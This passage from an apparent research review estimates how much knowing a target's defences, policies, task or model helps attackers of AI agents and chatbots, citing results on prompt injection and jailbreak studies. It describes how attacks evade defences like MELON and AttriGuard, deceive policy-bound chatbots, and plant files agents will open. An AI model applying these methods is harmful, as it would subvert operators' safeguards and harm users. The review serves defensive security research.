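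*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives one attacker all the information about its defence at once. The defence protects agents against hidden instructions by checking the actions they propose. It rewrites the outside text to remove anything that works as a command, then lets the agent decide again. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the defence concludes that the outside text caused it and blocks the action.

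To attack this defence, He and colleagues adapted the search method of Nasr and colleagues, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attacks. Their main change was to give this attacker model a description of the defence and a summary of how the defence responded to earlier attempts, including which actions it blocked. The attacker had 200 queries for each of 61 test cases. It succeeded in 4 cases when the target used Gemini 2.5 and in 6 when the target used Llama 3.3. The fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence, had succeeded in none.

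The rise from zero combines the effects of the description, the feedback and the 200 attempts. The rise was much larger for other defences. Against MELON, which also runs the agent a second time to see what caused an action, success on Gemini went from 0% to 82%. He and colleagues don't report running the same search without the description, which could have separated some of these effects.

Nasr and colleagues explain that security researchers usually assume the adversary knows the system's design, so that a defence doesn't get credit for the attacker's ignorance. A test built on that assumption needs only a well-informed attacker to show how strong the defence is, so it makes sense that an uninformed attacker wasn't included for comparison.

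The attacks show that the attacker used its information about the defence, but not that the information helped. Some were written to stop the defence from rewriting the hidden instructions, which makes little sense unless the attacker had been told about the rewriting step. None of these worked. All the successful attacks were meant to get the agent to visit a particular website. They mentioned that the site had more information, without commanding the agent to go there. The agent could treat the visit as part of the user's task, so it still proposed the visit after the defence had removed any commands.

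Such an attack fits the defence's rule, and an attacker that had read the rule might have written it deliberately. It could also have reached the same text from feedback, by noticing that blunt commands were blocked. Half of the successes on Gemini took no more than six or seven queries, and raising the budget to 500 produced no more successes. The limit was probably the goals rather than the number of attempts, since only one goal could easily pass as something the user wanted.

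### Decision rules and component names

He and colleagues also report a comparison that comes close to varying only the names of components. Two of their fixed attacks use almost the same text, but one also lists the tools available to the agent and adds a note on filling in values. Here the agent reads the list, not an attacker model, so the comparison shows whether component names make the attack text more effective. These are the success rates without any defence, on two sets of test cases:

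| Test set and target model | Without tool list | With tool list |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% | 18.8% |
| AgentDojo (two of four environments), Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Agent Security Bench, Gemini 2.5 | 61.8% | 63.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4.1-mini | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Agent Security Bench, Qwen3 32B | 86.8% | 95.5% |
| Agent Security Bench, Llama 3.3 70B | 47.5% | 45.5% |

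The list made little difference for most targets, but it was associated with gains of 6 points on Llama 3 8B and 9 points on Qwen3. The Qwen3 figure needs some caution, because Agent Security Bench counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, and in some of its cases the user has asked for that use.

An attacker would benefit most from knowing which approach works on its target, and a list of components rarely includes that information. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test on a very small model in which one family of attacks succeeded in about 50% of attempts and another in 4%. Adding a warning to the model's prompt lowered the best family's rate only to 46%. Each figure comes from 24 samples, so the exact rates are uncertain, but for an attacker with few attempts, the choice of family mattered far more than the warning.

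The evidence therefore suggests that attackers benefit more from learning how a defence makes decisions than from learning the names of its parts. Only the Uber experiment compared the two directly, and its published results don't include counts. The distinction also depends on the defence. In AgentShield, any call to a fake tool triggers an alarm, so the tool's name reveals part of the decision rule even though it looks like a component name.

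Even knowing the complete rule helps an attacker only if their goal fits within it. An attacker who wants money sent to a new account gains little from knowing that AgentShield allows transfers only to approved accounts. An attacker who can choose another goal has more use for the same information, because Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that AgentShield would not detect an attack that stays within approved tools, values and recipients. Uber's rule may leave attackers more room, because a language model applies it and they can try different ways of phrasing the same goal.

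## Attackers told about the target's rules, tasks or underlying model

An attacker can know or guess a target's rules, task or underlying model without knowing anything about its filters. A customer can read an airline's refund policy, a colleague may know what an agent is working on, and anyone can guess which company's model is answering. Most experiments on this kind of knowledge use agents with tools, and several test prompt injections instead of jailbreaks.

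### The company's policy

CRAFT, the attack system that Nakash and colleagues built at IBM, gives four jobs to language models. The first model reads the company's whole policy and copies out the passages relevant to the forbidden request. The second uses those passages to plan a deception, usually a false claim that would make the request acceptable if the chatbot believed it. The third lists true facts that the attacker should not mention. The fourth holds the conversation, which can last up to 30 turns, following instructions from the second and third. For example, if the attacker wants to cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation, the policy shows which circumstances would make it qualify, and the attacker can falsely claim one of them.

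The policy is part of the chatbot's system prompt, so CRAFT is also close to a test of an attacker that has the system prompt word for word.

To find suitable attack goals, the researchers took 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and ran them on an agent with no policy to follow. They compared its actions with the correct ones and kept the 20 tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids. An attack succeeds only if the chatbot carries out the forbidden action. Other mistakes by the chatbot don't count, because the attacker gains nothing from them.

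GPT-4o played both attacker and chatbot in the main comparison, with four runs of each scenario:

| Attack | Success per run | At least one success in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Insistent repetition | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Naive customer | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| "DAN" | 35.0% | 50.0% |

DAN, a well-known generic jailbreak prompt, did worse than simply asking. It was written to get around safety training, which is probably not what stops a chatbot from cancelling a ticket. Using it may also make the customer look suspicious.

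As in the comparison of attacker models, these gaps don't separate the effect of knowing the policy from the effect of planning. CRAFT also writes new instructions for each request, while the other attacks reuse one short instruction. It's also unclear whether the other attackers lacked the policy. The paper's appendix says that all the attacks share a prompt template with an optional slot for the policy text. Nakash and colleagues don't specify which attacks included the policy, except that the naive customer did not. If the emotional manipulator had it too, its 20-point deficit reflects planning much more than knowledge.

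The ablation, which removed parts of CRAFT one or two at a time, comes closer to separating the two. Four of its results form a rough two-by-two comparison, where "planning" means both the model that plans the deception and the one that lists what to avoid.

| | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy analyser | 42.5% (naive customer) | 55.0% |
| With the policy analyser | 50.0% | 70.0% |

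On this reading, analysing the policy added 7.5 points for an attacker without a plan and 15 points for one with a plan. That is plausible, since a rule only helps an attacker who has worked out how to use it. But each condition had 80 runs, so the difference between the two gains is six runs. The naive customer also has its own prompt, so it isn't exactly CRAFT with everything removed.

A more serious ambiguity is what the 55.0% measures. Nakash and colleagues write of removing the policy analyser or "the policy knowledge itself", as if these were two tests, but they report only one result. If the planner still had the full policy, the 15 points measure the benefit of picking out the relevant passages, and the benefit of knowing the policy at all could be larger. If the planner did not have the policy, the 15 points are close to what an attacker that plans gains from a description of its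 target.

The other two ablations each removed one planning model. Removing the one that lists what to avoid lowered success only to 67.5%. Removing the one that plans the deception lowered it to 46.6%, a bigger drop than removing the policy analyser caused. The exact figure is doubtful, because no number of successes in 80 runs gives 46.6%. It is also slightly below the 50.0% for removing both planning models, so a list of things to avoid seems to help little without a plan.

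CRAFT, which reads the chatbot's policy and plans around it, kept its advantage over the naive customer when the researchers tried to defend the chatbot by reminding it of the relevant policy passages before each reply. With GPT-4o as the attacker, the reminders lowered average success from about 68% to 51% for CRAFT and from 50% to 34% for the naive customer, so the gap stayed at 17 or 18 points.

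### When the chatbot has to check

A second test, set in a retail shop, suggests that reading a rule helps an attacker less when the chatbot has to check the customer's claim. Nakash and colleagues required the chatbot to verify a secret token with a tool before handling an order, and the tool always reported that the token was wrong. An attacker that had read this rule still had no valid token, so it had to get the chatbot to skip the check or ignore the result. In the airline test, by contrast, an attacker could often succeed with a claim that the chatbot accepted without checking.

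With GPT-4o as the attacker, success in the retail test averaged 17.0% with CRAFT and 5.7% for the naive customer, a gap of about 11 points. The gap varied widely between chatbots. Against GPT-4o, CRAFT succeeded in 2.5% of runs and the naive customer in none. Against Qwen2.5, the figures were 31.7% and 18.3%. Both chatbots had the same rule, so the attacker's knowledge helped more against the one that didn't reliably enforce it.

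One of the paper's extra tests suggests that weak attacker models can sometimes use a plan. In the airline test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, went from 28.8% to 47.5% with CRAFT, a far larger improvement than GPT-4o-mini's average.

All of these models date from 2024, and all the CRAFT attackers had the complete and correct policy. Nakash and colleagues leave partial or inferred knowledge of a policy to future work. That case matters for companies whose policies aren't public, because a customer might know some rules from experience and guess the rest.

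### The user's task

Knowing the task can help in a different way when an attacker plants instructions in files, because the agent has to open the right file before the attack can begin. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that do finance, consulting and legal work in shared workspaces, each with 115 to 328 files plus email, chat and a calendar. The attacker is typically a colleague who can add files to shared folders but doesn't know which ones the agent will read.

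One comparison tested attackers with and without three or four keywords from the user's request, such as the company's name and the type of analysis. Attackers with the keywords could use them in the names and text of their files, while the others used generic names. Exposure in the table is the share of runs in which the agent read the planted instructions. Each figure for a single model comes from 20 runs.

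| Target model | Success, with keywords | Success, without | Exposure, with keywords | Exposure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 45% | 85% | 70% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| All four | 52.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% | 86.3% |

This measures a description gain almost directly, although the description is only a few words long and concerns the task instead of the architecture. The gain averages 5 points, from 38 successes in 80 runs to 42 in 80. Yang and colleagues ran each attack only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

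The keywords seem to have led the agents to open more files without making the instructions inside more convincing. The agents read the planted text in 76 runs with keywords and 69 without, and in both cases about 55% of those runs ended in a successful attack. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, because it read the planted text in every run, with or without keywords, and the keywords brought no benefit.

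A different attack in the same benchmark gives a similar result. The attacker has no keywords but runs a program that watches which files the agent opens and changes them while it works. Across all 12 models tested, the agent read the injected instructions in 62% of these runs, and the attack succeeded in 17%. When an attacker with keywords planted text in advance, the figures were 89% and 23%. In both cases, a little over a quarter of the exposures led to success. This is only weak support, because the two attacks differ in many other ways.

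Two other attacks in *APEX-Harm* avoid the problem of exposure because the user asks the agent to run a script without knowing that the attacker controls it. One attacker knows the task and replaces a script written for it, while the other supplies a generic script and needs no keywords. When the goal required information from the agent's own work, the task-specific script succeeded in 81% of runs and the generic one in 73%. Yang and colleagues list the same access and permissions for both attackers, and the only difference in what they know is the keywords. However, the scripts also differ, and the tasks may too.

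Having the keywords seems to help the attacker much less than the user's request does. An attacker who had the keywords succeeded in 29% of runs when nobody had asked the agent to run anything and the attacker planted a script with a text file recommending it.

Attackers that know more can also do worse if they use the knowledge differently. Yang and colleagues tested two further attackers that had the user's complete request and a record of the agent doing the same task once before. Each picked a file that the agent had read that time and inserted instructions into it, either at the top or near a relevant keyword. They never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra and succeeded in 10% of runs against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attacker with a few keywords and a new file of its own succeeded in 50% and 75% of runs, respectively.

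The better-informed attackers also had trouble with exposure: the agents read the inserted text in only 20% to 60% of runs, even though each attacker had chosen a file from the agent's earlier run. An agent that repeats a task may open different files or read only part of a long one, so a record of one run is a less reliable guide to the next than it appears. The comparison doesn't show that the extra knowledge did harm, because these attackers also used a different method. An attacker with the full request could have created a well-named new file too.

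The most robust models often read planted instructions without following them, so keywords that help get a file opened can't help much against these models. When the attacker had the keywords, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 read the instructions in 80% or more of runs, but neither followed them in any of 30 runs. The four models in the keyword comparison were easier to attack. That made it possible to see a difference, but it also means the 5-point average may not apply to the most robust models.

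### Details of the target in the wording of the goal

An attacker can also get part of a description by accident, through the goal it is given. This appears to have happened in two trials of Promptfoo in *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing automated red-teaming services like Promptfoo. Its 46 scenarios are based on ten open-source agent applications, and it gives each service the objective and the operations that the attacker may use.

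In one trial, Promptfoo tried to make a coding agent reveal a secret key. Its first message asked for the key by its exact name in the agent's environment, which also appears in the scenario's objective. Most outsiders would have had to find out or guess which keys the agent held. The extra information didn't help in this case, since the agent refused in all ten exchanges.

In the other trial, Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee and tried to get confidential figures from an assistant in a group chat. The assistant didn't have the figures, but it could ask a second, private agent that did. Ordinary employees can't discover this agent, but the scenario's objective names it. The attack succeeded with the fifth and last message, after Promptfoo told the assistant to contact the private agent directly. Zhou and colleagues don't say how Promptfoo learned of the agent, but the objective is the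 most likely source.

If so, the decisive fact was about the target's architecture, and the objective alone would have revealed it to an attacker given no other description. Comparing an informed attacker with a generic one in this scenario would then underestimate the gain from the description. Restating the goal as "obtain the figures in the memo" would remove that fact from the objective.

Zhou and colleagues say that the two cases don't establish how the services compare in performance. The cases also can't show how much the information helped, because there was no run without it. Promptfoo got some of what it used from the target itself. For instance, when the assistant asked for proof of authorisation, Promptfoo claimed in its next message to have it. Zhou and colleagues class RedAgent, an older autonomous attacker designed for "context-aware" red teaming, with the methods that use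 feedback from the target to refine their attacks.

### Correct and incorrect names

The simplest description anyone has tested consists of two names, the user's and the model's. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used a fictitious banking agent from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that work with tools. In the data the agent reads, the attacker hid text written as a message from the user to the model, asking it to email the user's personal details to an outside address. The researchers varied whether the message used the right names, the wrong ones or none, with GPT-4o as the target.

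| Names in the hidden text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.69% |
| Correct user | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 14.25% |
| Both correct | 16.79% |
| Wrong user | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 11.1% |

Alizadeh and colleagues report that correct user and model names increased success "by 4.1%", meaning 4.1 percentage points (from 12.69% to 16.79%), or about a third in relative terms. The user's name accounted for more of this increase than the model's name. A wrong name of either kind lowered success by about 1.6 points, as much as the correct model name raised it. An attacker guessing the model's name would therefore need to be right about half the time to avoid lowering its average success rate.

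These results may rest on very few attacks. The paper's main experiment combined 16 user tasks with four versions of the hidden request, giving 64 cases per model. If the test of names used the same cases, each success is worth about 1.6 percentage points. Both names together would then have added two or three successes, and a wrong name would have led to one fewer.

Also, no attacker model read the names and changed its approach, as one usually could with an architecture description. The names went straight into the message, where they could make it more believable to the target, much like the tool lists that He and colleagues added to their fixed attacks. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker that uses the model's name to decide what to try.

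### Choosing an attack for a known model

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) is mainly about systems that choose which model should answer a request, but it also examines how to choose an attack template. Bhatti and Vaddina used published records of attacks on five models. In each attack, the agent came across malicious instructions while it was working, and these followed one of six templates. Bhatti and Vaddina wrote no new attacks and used no attacker model. They applied simple rules for choosing a template and looked up how well the chosen template had done.

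The *generic* attacker doesn't know which model it faces, so it has to use one template against all five. The *targeted* attacker knows the model and can choose a template for each. Both choose on the basis of half of the recorded runs, and their scores come from the other half. This prevents a template from looking good only because it was lucky in the runs used to select it. A third attacker, the *static* one, always uses the most common template. The results are averages over 200 ways of splitting the runs:

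| Attacker | Attack success | Model voices suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 70.27% | 6.24% |
| Generic | 70.18% | 6.31% |
| Targeted | 80.62% | 2.25% |

The difference between the targeted and generic attackers estimates V, the value of knowing the target for an ideal attacker, because a rule makes the choice, so an attacker model's mistakes can't affect it. On these figures, V is 10.44 points. Bhatti and Vaddina report almost the same gain, 10.35 points, but they compare the targeted attacker with the static one.

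Most of this gain may not come from knowing the model, because the records don't cover every template equally in every setup. If one template ran mostly in setups where attacks tend to work, choosing it would look like good targeting even if it were no better than the others. The gain is also concentrated in GPT-5.4-mini, where attack success rose from 53.9% to 95.7%, and GPT-5.4, where it rose from 50.4% to 62.9%. Two other models were still attacked with the static template, and success fell slightly on GPT-4o.

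Bhatti and Vaddina therefore tried to match comparable runs. When they counted only runs with the same index number under both templates, the targeted attacker's advantage over the static one fell from 10.35 points to 3.75. When they also required the same sandbox setting, it fell to 1.31 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 8.2. They consider this matching a first attempt, because runs that share an index number have no real connection.

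A better comparison matched the runs by their actual configuration. The change in success then depended on whether each configuration was weighted equally or by its number of runs, and GPT-4o was harder to attack with both weightings. So there is no reliable evidence that knowing the model increased success. This agrees with Uber's finding about the exact model.

The templates also limited what the targeted attacker could gain. Each model had only three to six available, and the static template was already the most successful overall, so a generic attacker lost little by using it everywhere. One model's responses expressed suspicion in at least 99% of runs with three of the templates, but in only 6.7% with the template that worked best. The choice of template mattered a great deal for that model, but an attacker would have made the same choice without knowing the model's name. An attacker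 that can write a new attack for a particular model might gain more from being told which model it is.

### Getting past one model's suspicion

The effect on suspicion held up much better. With matched configurations, the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 said it had noticed the malicious instructions fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. A language model had labeled the runs, so Bhatti and Vaddina checked its labels by searching the agent's output for a fixed list of words and phrases. They found the drop again in each of the three configurations where both templates had been used. The other four models showed no change. Three never voiced suspicion under either template, and the static template was already the one the fourth was least likely to notice.

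Across all runs without an added defence, attacks succeeded in 0.4% of those where the model voiced suspicion and 63.1% of the rest. But the same judge decided both whether the model had noticed the attack and whether the attack had succeeded, which could exaggerate the connection. A model may also fail to mention an attack for reasons unrelated to whether it complies.

Whether the targeted attacker benefits also depends on how the rest of the system responds to the model's suspicion. Bhatti and Vaddina used the recorded runs to estimate what would happen in a system that lets the first model continue if it expresses suspicion, since it is already declining, and otherwise hands the task to a second model. Because the models rarely express suspicion, the second model would handle 94% to 98% of tasks. An attacker that chose its template to suit the first model would therefore usually face the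 second one instead.

In this simulated system, a true but incomplete description led the attacker to a worse choice of template. Choosing a template for the first model reduced the estimated success of attacks by 4.9 to 10.6 points compared with the static template. The reduction came from one possible second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every template except the static one. Without that model, the targeted attacker's estimated success rose by 2.3 to 8.9 points. Nobody ran the complete system, and the estimate assumes that the first model expresses suspicion in its output before it does any damage.

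## Attackers that learn about the target by querying it

An attacker that starts without a description can still learn about the target from its responses. If it learns quickly, a description mostly just saves it a few queries. If the responses reveal almost nothing, or the attacker can make only a few queries, a description may be the only way to learn what it needs. In most experiments on this question, attackers got detailed feedback and many queries, and the feedback made up for much of what they didn't know. Even so, knowing the defence added 19 points in the one direct comparison.

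### What feedback reveals

| Feedback | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block notice | Some check rejected the message or the answer | Which check, and for what reason |
| Reply | How the target understood the request, and sometimes the rule behind a refusal | Whether a filter or the main model refused |
| Score | Whether one attempt came closer than another | What made the difference, and whether the judge was right |
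| Execution trace | Which documents and tools the target used, and where the attempt failed | The rules of any component that doesn't appear in the trace |

If the block notice never changes, an attacker learns only whether each query was blocked. That yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so finding a four-digit PIN can take 14 queries, because 13 answers can distinguish only 8,192 of the 10,000 possible PINs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of this kind, in which an attacker model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections worked out a secret PIN in the target's instructions by repeatedly narrowing the range.

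There are far fewer ways to arrange a chatbot's defences than there are possible PINs. If a target had a defence in exactly one of the six places that Luo and Han distinguish, three reliable answers would reveal which one. Real answers are less reliable because the main model may refuse the same message that a filter would have blocked.

An attacker can still infer a component that nobody told it about by comparing responses. According to Nasr and colleagues, a filter typically replaces whatever it rejects with a stock refusal, so identical refusals to very different messages suggest a separate filter. In an invented example, an attacker thinks a filter is 50% likely, and its test messages get a stock refusal 90% of the time if there is a filter and 40% if there isn't. One stock refusal raises the probability of a filter to 69%, and three in a row raise it to 92%, provided that the messages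 differ enough to count as separate evidence. Those three queries would use more than half of the attacker's total if it had only five, but less than 1% if it had 800.

An attacker may not need to identify the component. If it drops the approaches that fail and varies the ones that come close, it can adapt to a filter without detecting it.

That kind of search needs feedback that shows partial progress. Nasr and colleagues argue that a bare success-or-failure signal turns the search into little more than random guessing. They therefore gave their attacker model the target's output and a score from 1 to 10 from a second model. In one of their tests, however, the attacker learned to raise its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence.

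### Adaptive attacks on published defences

The best-known evidence of what such attackers can do comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026). Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including added instructions, extra training, separate filters and two methods that rely on a secret. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

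This is strong evidence against testing a defence only with a fixed set of old attacks, because a defence can block all of them and still fail against a new one written for it. But the result doesn't isolate the description gain, because the new attackers had several advantages at once. Some attacker models read the methodology section of the defence's paper, then had 32 sessions of five rounds on each case, with further training along the way. Others ran a search of up to 800 queries per case. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

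The paper's baseline suggests that knowledge of the defences explains little of the increase. Nasr and colleagues ran both a fixed attack template and the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo, with and without added defences. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and PromptGuard is a filter that looks for injected instructions. Each cell gives the success rate of the fixed template, then of the search.

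| Target model | No added defence | Spotlighting | PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 26% → 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 35% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 75% |

Success rose by 65 to 75 points even in the first column, where there was no added defence to know about. Most of the increases in the other columns are about the same size, so search, feedback and extra attempts were evidently enough to produce them.

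One defence, MELON, was tested against attackers with different amounts of information about it. MELON runs the agent a second time with different instructions and triggers an alarm if that run repeats a tool call from the first. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed template succeeded in 23% of cases. The search succeeded in 76% when the attacker model had no information about MELON, and in 95% when it had the paper and the code. Searching without that information therefore added 53 points, about three quarters of the total gain, and the information added the other 19.

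This 19-point gain is the closest thing to a measurement of how much a description helps an attacker with plenty of feedback. It probably overstates what an ordinary description would add. The attacker had the complete paper and implementation, and MELON depends on attackers not knowing about the second run, so any accurate description reveals what it needs to hide. The test also covers only one target model. If both searches used all 80 cases, the gain is about 15 cases, and Nasr and colleagues say that results vary a lot between searches.

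The gain persisted even with this many queries allowed, whereas in the earlier example with two targets it had almost disappeared after 40 attempts. The uninformed attacker seems to have succeeded by luck, finding texts that happened to work only in the first run without learning why they worked. The informed attacker soon found a strategy aimed at the second run. Half of its successes then took no more than 13 queries, compared with 14 against the same model with no defence, so MELON barely slowed the attacker once it knew how the defence worked.

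A description alone was not always enough, though. Data Sentinel is another defence that relies on a secret, and the attacker model trained against it had the methodology section from the start. Its first proposals failed immediately. Partway through training, it found a few attempts that partly worked, refined them quickly, and ended with an attack that exploited specific details of the defence. The attacker may have needed feedback before it could use the description, or it may have learned everything from the feedback. There was no run without the methodology section to rule out the second explanation.

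By contrast, nobody told the human participants which defences were in place or which models they were attacking, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. Participants may also have been able to guess more than they were told, because each task appeared once with a defence and once without, and anyone who tried both could compare the responses.

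Some defences leave little for either attacker to exploit. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all of the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because injected text can't change the plan and most of the attacks would fail by design. An attacker who knew the target worked this way could avoid wasting 800 queries, but wouldn't succeed more often.

### When the defence changes

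A record of which attacks worked on similar targets can also stand in for a description of the target. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares such records with two other sources of information. In this study, a scheduler puts 30 existing jailbreaks in order, and the system tries the first five on each harmful request, stopping if one succeeds.

The simplest scheduler uses an old ranking, based on each attack's success rate on 50 other requests. A second has GPT-4o adjust this ranking for each new request after reading short descriptions of the attacks and the target model. The third updates the old success rates with feedback, which consists only of whether each attack worked on earlier requests. The fourth combines all of this. These are the shares of requests on which an attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded within five attempts:

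| Defence | Old ranking | With GPT-4o's guidance | With feedback | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 77.0% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 62.0% | 67.0% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 51.0% | 54.0% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| LlamaGuard | 19.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 34.6% |

With no added defence, the old ranking works so well that the other information hardly matters. Adding LlamaGuard, a separate filter, makes the ranking outdated, because an attack that is good at persuading the model isn't necessarily good at getting past a filter. The top-ranked attack dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh became the best. With the old ranking, the success rate was 19% after three attempts and no higher after five, perhaps because the attacks near the top failed for the same reason.

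GPT-4o's guidance raised success under LlamaGuard by 9 points, although the architecture description it read covered the model and left out the filter. Knowledge of the defence therefore can't explain the improvement. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's instructions called for different kinds of attack near the top of the list. This hedges against an unknown defence, much as a generic attacker does when it divides its attempts between approaches.

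The study also tested the schedulers without the old success rates, which comes closer to comparing feedback with a description. These are the success rates on the first attempt at each request, with no added defence:

| Target model | Random order | Guidance only | Feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 47% | 78% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18% | 34% | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 20% | 40% | 32% |

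Feedback did better than guidance on all three models. However, the feedback scheduler carried over what it learned about a model from one request to the next, so by the later requests it had a long record of what worked. Averaging over all the requests obscures its slow start. An attacker with one goal and five queries would have no such record but could use the guidance from the first query.

It seems odd that adding feedback to the guidance made no difference on DeepSeek, where feedback alone did so much better. The formula for combining them probably explains it. GPT-4o's ranking gives each attack between 1 and 30 points, and the feedback adds

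ln((1 + earlier successes) / (1 + earlier failures)).

An attack that fails 100 times without a success loses only 4.6 points, so it drops fewer than five places if the other attacks stay where they are. The combined scheduler therefore mostly follows GPT-4o's initial guess, even when the evidence against it is overwhelming. A formula that gave more weight to feedback might have combined the guess and the feedback much better.

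### Practice against the target

GPT-Red gets much more detailed feedback than the schedulers. Wallace and colleagues trained it by having it attack a range of models while those models learned to resist it. It usually starts with the user's latest message and the document or tool result where its text will appear. After each practice query, it can get the judges' feedback and sometimes a full record of what the target did. It often also gets the probabilities the target assigned to its tokens, which an outsider would rarely see.

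One experiment in the paper separates the benefit of feedback from the benefit of more attempts. An attacker model without GPT-Red's training attacked a GPT-5-series model under two conditions with equal numbers of queries. In one, every attempt was independent, and in the other, the attacker saw the results of its earlier attempts. Success rose with the number of queries in both conditions, but it was higher with feedback, and the difference grew as queries increased. Because the query counts were equal, the extra success must have come from the attacker's use of feedback.

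In a second experiment, GPT-5.5 attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public prompt injection competition. With a single attack and no access to the target, it did about as well as the human competitors. When it could query the target first, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. Access gave the attacker extra attempts as well as information, so this comparison shows the effect of information less clearly than the first.

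An attacker that can find a model's weaknesses by querying it may also have little use for the model's name. An early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed models, and Wallace and colleagues then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that GPT-Red had adapted to each model's weaknesses. Feedback might also help explain the Uber result on model names, since those attackers could try again after a failure.

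### Reusing what feedback has taught

Attackers can also turn feedback into something like a description of the target. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the attacker runs experiments on coding agents and reads the execution traces. It records why an attack worked, what condition it depended on, and what evidence would disprove this explanation. It has information about the task, the goal, the model under attack and the public tools, but not about the agent's private instructions or safety logic. After 28 to 100 practice attempts in each setting, the attacker gets one attempt at each new case, with no search or feedback.

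Success on these new cases averaged 47.0% over 18 combinations of benchmark, agent and model. AutoRISE, the best of five other methods that also practised first, averaged 32.8%. Mao and colleagues also replayed the attacks published with each benchmark, which required no practice at all. Averaged over the agents and models, the results were:

| Benchmark | Published attacks | AutoRISE | Recorded explanations |
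|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 60.0% | 54.1% | 76.1% |
| AgentDyn | 8.0% | 6.3% | 22.6% |
| DTap | 42.9% | 38.1% | 42.2% |

The published attacks average 37.0%, more than AutoRISE, so the advantage of the recorded explanations is closer to 10 points than 14. The explanations gave no advantage on DTap. Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 developed the explanations during practice, while Qwen-3.7-Max practised for the other methods, so a stronger model might explain part of the difference.

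When Mao and colleagues removed the component that checks the explanations for errors and gaps, success during practice barely changed, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new cases fell by 17.8 points. As with the uninformed attacker against MELON, feedback can lead to a working attack without showing why it works, which leaves the attacker with less to apply to the next case.

The attackers described above still knew the task when they lost feedback, but *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also tested attacks without either. With task knowledge and feedback, the attacker succeeded in 15.63% of cases on its first attempt and 32.12% within three. Without execution feedback, success was only 3.65% when the task's objective had changed and 2.78% when the task was random. The drop can't be attributed to any one change, because task knowledge and feedback were removed together, and fixed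 rules also replaced the language model that had been adapting the attacks. The paper doesn't specify which target or how many attempts the two low figures refer to. Still, they suggest that success rates from well-informed laboratory attackers may be a poor guide to how an outsider who sees almost nothing would do.

### When a description should matter most

Most of these attackers could fail repeatedly at no cost. An outsider who attacks a live chatbot may lose the account, or alert the operator, who then fixes the weakness. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure ends the attack with probability d. If attempts are independent and there is no other limit on their number, the chance of eventual success is

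S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

In this invented example, a description raises p from 10% to 20%:

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Informed attacker | Generic attacker | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| 5% | 83% | 69% | 14 |
| 20% | 56% | 36% | 20 |
| 50% | 33% | 18% | 15 |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 10 |

If failures never end the attack, both attackers eventually succeed. The description adds the most percentage points to the chance of success when about one failure in six ends the attack, because the generic attacker then often loses access before it finds something that works. The relative gain is largest when the first failure always ends the attack, in which case the description doubles the chance of success. A generic attacker that learns from its failures would do better than these figures, but only if it keeps its access long enough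 to use what it learns.

A description should also matter more to someone planting a prompt injection than to a jailbreaker with the same number of attempts. A jailbreaker reads every reply, but as Rong and colleagues point out, an attacker who plants text for someone else's agent typically can't watch the agent work. The attacker may learn only that an expected email never arrived, which could mean that the agent didn't open the file, ignored the instruction or ran into a filter. With a description of how the agent handles outside documents, the attacker could rule out some of these explanations.

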